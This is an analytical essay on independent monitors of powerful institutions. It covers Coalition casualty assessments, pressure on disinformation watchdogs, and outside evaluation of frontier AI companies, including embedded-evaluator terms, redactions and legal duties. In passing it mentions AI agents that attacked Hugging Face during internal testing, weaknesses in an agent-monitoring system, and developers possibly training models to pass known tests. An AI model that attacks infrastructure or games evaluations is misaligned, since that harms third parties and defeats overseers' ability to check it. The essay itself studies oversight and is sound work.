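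There is good reason to reject an allegation if accurate strike records show no strike nearby, and reason to leave it undecided if it is vague. Townsend also argued that such claims strengthened Islamic State's hold on civilians and put them at greater risk. That might justify care in publishing an allegation, but it isn't evidence about whether the people died.

Townsend called Airwars' sources often questionable and said nothing about its funders. By refusing money from the governments it monitors, Airwars deprived the Coalition of an easy objection, but this didn't lead the Coalition to accept more allegations.

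#### What the declassified files showed

After a lawsuit, *The New York Times* obtained more than 1,300 of the Coalition's internal assessments. *Coalition's 'request for information' system in the spotlight* (Piper, Dyke and Varghese, 2022) used them to follow 70 cases in which the Coalition had asked Airwars for more details. The Coalition had accepted three and rejected 67, although in 37 cases Airwars had supplied exactly what the Coalition asked for. In at least 18 cases the Coalition had closed the file before Airwars replied, and there was no sign that it ever reopened one.

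One allegation was that an attack in eastern Mosul had killed up to 22 civilians. The Coalition asked which of three neighbourhoods they had died in. Airwars sent the exact time and coordinates of an air strike in one, Ma'moon, and explained that local sources hadn't separated the deaths by neighbourhood. The Coalition rejected the allegation because it had made no strikes in Mushayrifa, one of the other two.

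Airwars was investigating how its own work had been treated, and the cases don't represent all the Coalition's decisions because they were ones where the Coalition had wanted more information. But the files are the Coalition's own, and when a case was closed before the reply, the quality of the reply can hardly explain the closure.

Overwork is a possible explanation that doesn't require bad faith, although the Coalition chose how many assessors to employ. In the December shown in the table, it started with 603 open reports, received 21 more and completed 218, or about seven a day. Assessors with that workload could save a lot of time by closing a file at the first unanswered question.

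The Coalition also relied heavily on aerial video, which is a poor way to detect civilian casualties. An internal US review, quoted in Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*, found that video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them. At that miss rate, an assessor who thinks an allegation is 50% likely to be true should lower that only to about 48% after seeing no casualties on the video. The true miss rate may be lower, because the military probably sent investigators mainly where it already had doubts.

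The Coalition accepted some findings that did not suit it. By March 2025 it had conceded more than 300 of the 2,978 incidents in Airwars' archive. Referrals from Airwars accounted for over 40% of the incidents that the US Defense Department had admitted, according to Airwars' *Dutch MoD releases results of largest ever assessment of civilian harm allegations*. But the Coalition could accept an incident without accepting the reported death toll. After one attack on Tabaqa in Syria, exact coordinates from Airwars led it to admit one death, while local sources had reported between 10 and 20.

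#### One air strike and two governments

On 22 March 2016, Dutch aircraft bombed a residential building at the University of Mosul. In 2017, Airwars told the US military that the strike might have killed civilians. CENTCOM called the allegation non-credible for lack of information, and nobody told the Netherlands about it.

Dutch journalists reported in 2023 on the 2016 strike in Mosul. The defence ministry then sent investigators to the site and interviewed witnesses. In March 2026 it acknowledged that the strike had killed two men, four women and a child. The American intelligence behind the strike had last been updated seven weeks earlier. The defence minister apologised and promised the families compensation, according to DutchNews' *Dutch apologise to victims of Mosul bombing in 2016*. US Central Command still considers the allegation non-credible for lack of information, according to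 Just Security, even though the Dutch have published their own information.

This case distinguishes between the explanations better than any total does. The evidence may have been weak in 2017, so the first American rejection fits either explanation. Evidence quality doesn't explain the later refusal to change the label, because the stated ground no longer applies. Self-interest or inertia could explain it. The Dutch accepted a finding that was more embarrassing for them, since their own pilots had dropped the bombs.

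The Dutch government's interests had probably changed by then. It had faced years of criticism and a court case over its handling of an earlier Dutch strike, on Hawija in 2015, which killed about 80 civilians. Another denial could have done it more harm than an apology. A government can therefore accept an unwelcome finding out of self-interest if journalists, courts or a parliament make denial damaging. CENTCOM was under much less pressure over this strike.

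Even the Dutch ministry didn't accept every allegation Airwars sent. It reviewed 61 others, ruled out Dutch involvement in 39, and said that 22 lacked sufficient detail. Airwars had deliberately included incidents up to 15 kilometres from a Dutch strike. The Coalition had previously rejected 14 of the 22, but the ministry left them undecided, which is more accurate when nobody can check a case. It also explained its criteria so that Airwars could supply better information next time.

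### Official action against monitors of disinformation and media

American officials have sometimes used their powers against a monitor as well as dismissing its findings. In 2023 a Republican-led House committee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university centre that studied the abuse of social media. Its researchers had reported misleading posts to social media companies during the 2020 election, and the committee accused the researchers of helping the government censor Americans. The centre lost its founding director in 2023 and most of its remaining staff in 2024. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the centre, but said its founding grants would soon run out.

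In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in a related case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, that the people suing federal officials over content moderation lacked standing. It did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. A separate lawsuit against the Stanford researchers continued after the ruling.

Media Matters, a liberal nonprofit that monitors conservative media, reported in November 2023 that advertisements for major brands had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Texas's attorney general opened an investigation, which federal courts blocked. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded the group's documents in May 2025. In August a judge blocked that demand too, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. In October an appeals court refused to lift the judge's order while it considered the FTC's appeal.

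NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites and sells its ratings to advertisers, received a similar demand. The FTC also attached conditions to the merger of two advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic. NewsGuard says these conditions prevent the merged company from using its ratings. It sued the FTC in February 2026.

Funding was a real part of the argument only in Stanford's case. The US Constitution restricts censorship by the government, not by a private university, so critics needed to connect the centre to the state. The centre had received a federal research grant, which was relevant but is weak evidence that the government directed the research. NewsGuard's critics similarly pointed to a Pentagon contract worth about $750,000.

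Yet officials also pursued Media Matters, which relies on private donors. A university centre with public grants, a nonprofit with donors and a company with customers all came under pressure, so the reason probably wasn't any one source of money. The judge's finding on retaliation is better evidence of motive, although it was preliminary. The pressure on NewsGuard targeted its funding. If advertisers can't buy its ratings, it loses income whether or not the ratings are accurate.

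### The parallel with AI evaluators

The Foundation for Freedom Online, an American group that campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, thinks AI evaluators are the next version of the disinformation monitors. Its paper *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes supposedly neutral experts who use alarm, allies in industry and links to government to become overseers of a new technology.

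Their main example of someone connecting the two fields is Aviv Ovadya. He was a fellow of the German Marshall Fund, which created the Hamilton 68 dashboard. In 2021 he suggested alternatives to simply restoring or banning Donald Trump's Facebook account, including a seven-day delay on posts. He later advised an OpenAI programme on public participation in setting rules for AI. The programme considered how AI assistants should handle public figures and disputed opinions.

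The comparison with NewsGuard is reasonable for evaluators that measure political bias in AI models, because they would face some of the same disputes. Someone who decides what a chatbot may say about a politician has power over political speech, and the public should know who chose them.

The comparison with Hamilton 68 is much weaker for METR, the group's main organisational example. People with opposite political views can run a programming task and see whether the program works. Outsiders can also check METR's time horizons, whereas nobody could check Hamilton 68's hidden list of accounts. The comparison is stronger for METR's assessment of Anthropic, which was heavily redacted.

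The Foundation for Freedom Online also objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither fact shows that a measurement is wrong. The objection about RAND is especially weak, because RAND's income isn't METR's, and federal funding is an odd reason to suspect an evaluator of serving AI companies.

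Two of the group's concerns still apply despite these differences. First, investors in AI companies do fund organisations that assess those companies. Second, if a law made embedded evaluators compulsory, evaluators could gain power over which systems companies may release. METR has no such power now, but people are entitled to ask who would choose the evaluators before a government gives them that power.

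### The White House and AI evaluators

In September 2026 the White House preferred to let AI companies police themselves under a voluntary framework, according to Curi. An official said that the companies had the most expertise and should first agree among themselves on what they wanted. The official added that they were free to slow down their own models if they thought the situation was so dire. The remark "These people are not 12-year-olds" reflected this attitude.

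Some White House officials have complained that evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. The complaint has a real basis, but it can't explain a preference for self-policing, because a company's employees are closer to it than METR is and depend on it for their salaries. An official concerned mainly with independence would look for evaluators with fewer ties, perhaps publicly funded and chosen by a public body. METR's ties also give officials who oppose outside oversight anyway a convenient extra argument. The complaint and the preference for self-policing may have come from different officials, so the inconsistency doesn't prove that any of them was insincere.

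Other proposals that month had the same weakness. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. A rival has little reason to be lenient but a strong reason to exaggerate faults and learn its competitor's secrets. A former Trump adviser wanted to bring in John Carmack, a famous programmer. Carmack's reputation might impress people who distrust METR, which would make him legitimate in Suchman's sense, but one person could hardly examine every frontier AI company. OpenAI proposed a voluntary system for reporting incidents, with outside auditors for complex cases. Henry Papadatos, head of the nonprofit SaferAI, welcomed such efforts but told Curi that they relied on companies' goodwill.

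The situation had changed at least partly by November, when OpenAI could present its agreements with METR and three other assessors as fulfilling the White House Accord. Outside assessment was now part of a policy that carried the White House's name, and METR's ties had not prevented it from being one of the assessors. But OpenAI had chosen its own assessors, so the Accord did little to address the officials' complaint that evaluators were too close to the companies they judged.

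## Why companies act on findings or ignore them

AI companies decide for themselves whether to act on an outsider's finding, and whether to tell anyone what they did. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper from the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for public evidence of those decisions. They drew 1,120 separate findings about frontier models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

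Most of these findings gave a company nothing specific to fix. The researchers kept 211 that were adverse, were based on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something the developers' own safety frameworks might treat as a credible hazard. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. Companies can't easily object to a standard taken from their own frameworks, and setting the criteria beforehand made it harder for the researchers to select only the worst cases.

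For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers identified no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a definite step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly said which finding had prompted it. Governments did little better, with some take-up in policy for 40 of the 211 findings and binding action in only one case.

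### What a missing response can mean

The 86% figure doesn't tell us how often companies did nothing. A company that quietly fixed a fault would count the same as one that ignored it. The 25 findings with a documented response, 14% of the total, depend on two unknown rates:

Share with a documented response = share acted on × share of those actions that the company publicly credits to the finding

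Very different rates of action would produce the same 14%:

| If companies publicly credited | They acted on |
|---|---|
| Every fix | 14% of findings |
| Half of fixes | 28% |
| One fix in four | 56% |
| One fix in seven | 98% |

Companies can have good reasons for not saying how they responded to a finding. Explaining how they closed a loophole may show attackers where to look for the next one. Their own staff may have found the fault first, or the company may have already retired the model. But the public record would look the same if the company had done nothing.

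The findings also vary in importance, and the reports contained an average of 2.5 each, so one decision to ignore a report could produce several missing responses. Whether a response was "proportionate" is a matter of judgement too, and Casper has a stake in the argument because he co-wrote a paper on embedded evaluators that recommends companies publish a reply to each assessment. Still, a company that did respond to one of the 154 findings can easily challenge the count by pointing to the document.

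Evaluators could better judge whether a company acted on their report by testing its next model. Suppose a model fails a test for a reported weakness 60% of the time, and its successor fails 20% of the time. If the failure rate for similar unreported weaknesses fell only from 60% to 45%, general progress would explain about 15 points of the 40-point improvement, and the other 25 would suggest that the company had acted on the report. The company's own testers might have found the weakness independently, but this comparison would be much better evidence than whether the company issued a press release.

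### What a company gains and risks

Companies benefit from outside evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, notes that it can build confidence in safety claims and supply expertise that a developer lacks. OpenAI says it uses outside assessors partly to guard against "self-confirmation", the tendency of people to approve their own work. A favourable report can also help a company sell to cautious customers, such as banks.

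Unfavourable reports carry risks for developers. A serious finding close to a launch can delay it while rivals release their own models. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), developers may also worry that evaluators who work inside the company will find improprieties that damage its reputation or expose it to legal action. A court could compel an evaluator to hand over its notes, and a plaintiff could use a written warning to show that the company knew about a danger.

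Under American law, if a company makes its product safer after someone is hurt, the plaintiff generally can't use that change to prove the company was at fault. This gives companies less of a legal excuse for not acting after an accident, but the rule doesn't cover warnings they received before it.

Given these incentives, companies will probably act mainly on findings that are cheap to fix. Suppose a weakness would cost a company an expected $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The company would pay $1 million for a new filter, but it wouldn't delay a release for two months at a cost of $500 million. The $20 million also excludes any harm to people who can't sue or take their business elsewhere, so a fix can be worthwhile for society and still lose the company money. Nobody has yet tested this prediction. A good start would be to sort the Belfer findings by how much each would have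 cost to fix.

### Access works much like payment

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies can still have an incentive to be lenient, because it risks losing access instead of fees. It needs a company's permission to study an unreleased model or the company's internal monitoring, and the company could refuse the next request after a harsh report.

In some ways, control over access gives more power over an evaluator than control over funding. An evaluator that loses a donor can look for another, but if Anthropic denies it access to the company, no one else can provide that access. A company can also show displeasure without ending the relationship, by offering fewer models next time, approving fewer staff, or taking longer to answer requests. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish any of these from ordinary caution about security.

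Even routine terms affect what an evaluator can do. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published companies' answers to a survey that asked, among other things, whether they kept records of what evaluators typed into their models before release. One company said it would ask the evaluators for permission to keep the records, and another said it would delete them on request when technically feasible. A developer that keeps evaluators' questions could train a later model to pass the same test.

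An evaluator that works with several companies depends less on any one of them, just as having several donors makes it less dependent on each donor. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that AI companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The worry about leaked secrets is reasonable. A rule covering only individuals would be tolerable, since an organisation could send different people to each company. If the rule covered whole organisations, though, each would depend on one host, and METR could not embed with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

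A company can give evaluators money along with access. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is an average of at least $200 million a year from each company, about 15 times METR's 2024 revenue. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A company that invests on this scale before standards exist will have a lot of influence over which practices become normal.

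### Critics who need no access

Companies have less power over groups that work from public information. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts grades the largest AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade in the December 2025 edition, a C+. No company got more than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people.

The panel uses public documents and the institute's survey, so a company that refuses to cooperate still gets a grade. That gives it a reason to answer the survey. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not complete the survey for the July 2025 edition but did for December's. Meta did not complete the December survey. Google DeepMind told the press that it would keep improving safety as its models advanced. xAI replied to reporters with "Legacy media lies", apparently an automated message.

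Filling in a survey takes little effort, though, and a company can do it without fixing anything. It can raise its grade by disclosing a policy it already has, so a better grade in the next edition might reflect better disclosure and no change in behaviour. The disclosure is still useful to readers, who can then check whether the company follows the policy.

OpenAI dealt with some of its critics by sending them subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk over its plan to restructure, the company subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. They included the Future of Life Institute, the youth-led advocacy group Encode, and the Midas Project, a small watchdog that follows AI companies.

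OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had supported Musk's side in court, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk, who owned a competitor. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, replied that Musk had not funded Encode. He objected that OpenAI had also demanded Encode's private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill, and accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project also denied any funding from Musk, and later said the dispute had made it practically impossible for his group to get insurance.

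A company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying for attacks that look independent. OpenAI had reason to ask in at least one case, because Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But it is hard to see what Encode's messages about a California bill could have revealed about Musk's lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who led work on OpenAI's mission, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

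Publishing a full list of donors would have met the fair part of OpenAI's demand, but a small group would still have had to pay legal bills, which can do it serious harm even if it has nothing to hide and wins every argument. The dispute shows that a company can put legal pressure on a monitor that works without access to its models. It doesn't show that OpenAI punishes adverse test results, since most of these groups were campaigning against its plans and had not tested its models.

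### What companies promised in September 2026

In a September essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors followed. The evaluators would be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and the company soon added that they should have "editorial independence". Charnock and colleagues report that Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support for the idea.

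In March one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several weaknesses that the company didn't know about. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days inside OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at data from the affected infrastructure.

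The report on that attack shows how a company can influence a text without controlling it. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information. After its comments, the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). They said they had left out nothing else relevant to their conclusions, apart from omissions they identified. Any author might make such changes after a helpful reader's comments, and the investigators deserve credit for disclosing them. But readers can't detect changes of emphasis and tone without seeing the earlier draft.

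OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published on 22 September, include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often give software companies such a period because publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers. But if the period is long enough, a report could come out after the public has moved on to a newer model.

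Meanwhile, the companies were negotiating terms that fitted poorly with their promises. Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. One of them thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Stan (2026) summarised the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could tell readers about large cuts.

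Anthropic's distinction makes some practical sense, because a newcomer is more likely to misread a result or accidentally reveal a secret. But a newcomer also has the least reputation and the most to gain from a second invitation, so approval rights over its first report would give the company the most control where the evaluator is least able to resist.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. The resulting November assessment was heavily redacted, so the promise to publish was kept less fully than the promise of access.

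### What OpenAI granted in November

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms gave them much less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR, "Nobody has access to internal Slack," the company's messaging system (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx also thought that only two of the four could really talk to employees.

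**Apollo Research** sent six people to OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access", which cover selected models, including unreleased ones, and records from training and monitoring. The team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

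Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and employees' honest mistakes, but an employee's warning may never reach the public if the only other evidence is in a system Apollo can't access.

**Transluce** agreed to a shorter pilot of six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It gets a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as selected evaluations and many transcripts. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but it provides computing, devices and a workspace, and it must approve each team member. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other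 non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models.

**METR** will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding desired results. METR can sample versions of the model from that run and read the monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on another assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

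**Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of AI models, has a role closer to a consultant's. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire might still hope for another offer.

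The best feature of these agreements is that Apollo and Transluce can tell readers about many of the limits on their work:

| What OpenAI does | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|
| Removes evidence from a report | How the removal affected the conclusions |
| Declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo | That it declined, and how this limits the conclusions |
| Refuses Transluce's request for more access | What Transluce asked for, and how the refusal affected its conclusions |
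| Keeps a model for internal use only | Nothing about Transluce's results on that model |

A disclosed refusal can be evidence of a problem. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious problem with OpenAI's training, and that OpenAI would decline to confirm an employee's account 60% of the time if there were a problem and 20% of the time if there weren't. With these invented numbers, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the reader's estimate to 43%. OpenAI could remove this signal by declining every request, because a refusal would then be equally likely whether or not there was a problem.

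The ban on publishing results about internal models is more damaging. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during internal testing. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught that kind of incident. Transluce will be able to examine at least one internal model but not publish the results. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also appeal to the committee over redactions and access. These arrangements are a real safeguard if the committee is willing to overrule the company's managers.

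Apollo's September article also said that meaningful outside testing requires the same access an employee has, but seven weeks later Apollo accepted less. This could be a sensible compromise, because limited access is better than none and Apollo can explain the limits. It also shows how little bargaining power even a well-known evaluator has. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent a definitive finding.

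The prospect of renewal also puts pressure on monitors. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details, so Transluce may be negotiating for the second assessment while it writes its report on the first. METR is in a similar position with its second assessment. Neither has shown any sign of holding back, and both have other work. A firm commitment to the second assessment before the first began would have removed this pressure.

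Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, defended the programme, saying that the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz hoped that the pilot would lead to the access Altman had promised.

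None of the terms Transluce lists requires OpenAI to reply publicly to a finding. Even if all four evaluators publish excellent reports, a later study like the Belfer Center's could again find no public reply. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a company publish which recommendations it will adopt and its plan for adopting them, then report on its progress. They also want the company to share anything an evaluator requests unless it can give a specific reason for refusing.

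### What legal duties add

A law can ensure that a company is evaluated even when it would rather not be. Under Illinois' SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues list among regulatory requirements for outside evaluation, large frontier developers must hire a third party to audit them independently each year. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the section of the bill that requires the audit. Under that section, the developer must also publish a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its measures against them.

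Compliance audits would make it harder for a company to publish a framework and then forget about it. But they would check whether the company follows its framework, not whether its model is safe, so a company with an undemanding framework might pass easily. The developer also hires and pays the auditor, so the client-pays problem remains.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to testing the models themselves. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, requires signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. Exceptions include models no riskier than one already shown to be safe enough, and cases where a company searches early but can't find a suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot because the field has so few evaluators.

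Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. But the AI Act behind the code is binding, and companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply. The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025. It set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company could still give the Commission a full account of its evaluations while telling the public very little.

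A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further than the Illinois audit by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic disagrees with Google, OpenAI and other large technology companies about the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. A company that already hosts evaluators has less to lose from such a law and might gain if its rivals had to bear the same cost. More frequent assessments would also suit the field because a yearly audit could easily miss several generations of models.

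American transport safety provides a model for requiring companies to answer evaluators without letting evaluators give them orders. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but can't make anyone adopt them. When it addresses a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board also publishes whether it considers each recipient's response acceptable. Under a similar rule for AI, a company could reject a finding it thought was wrong, but it would have to give its reasons, and readers could judge them.
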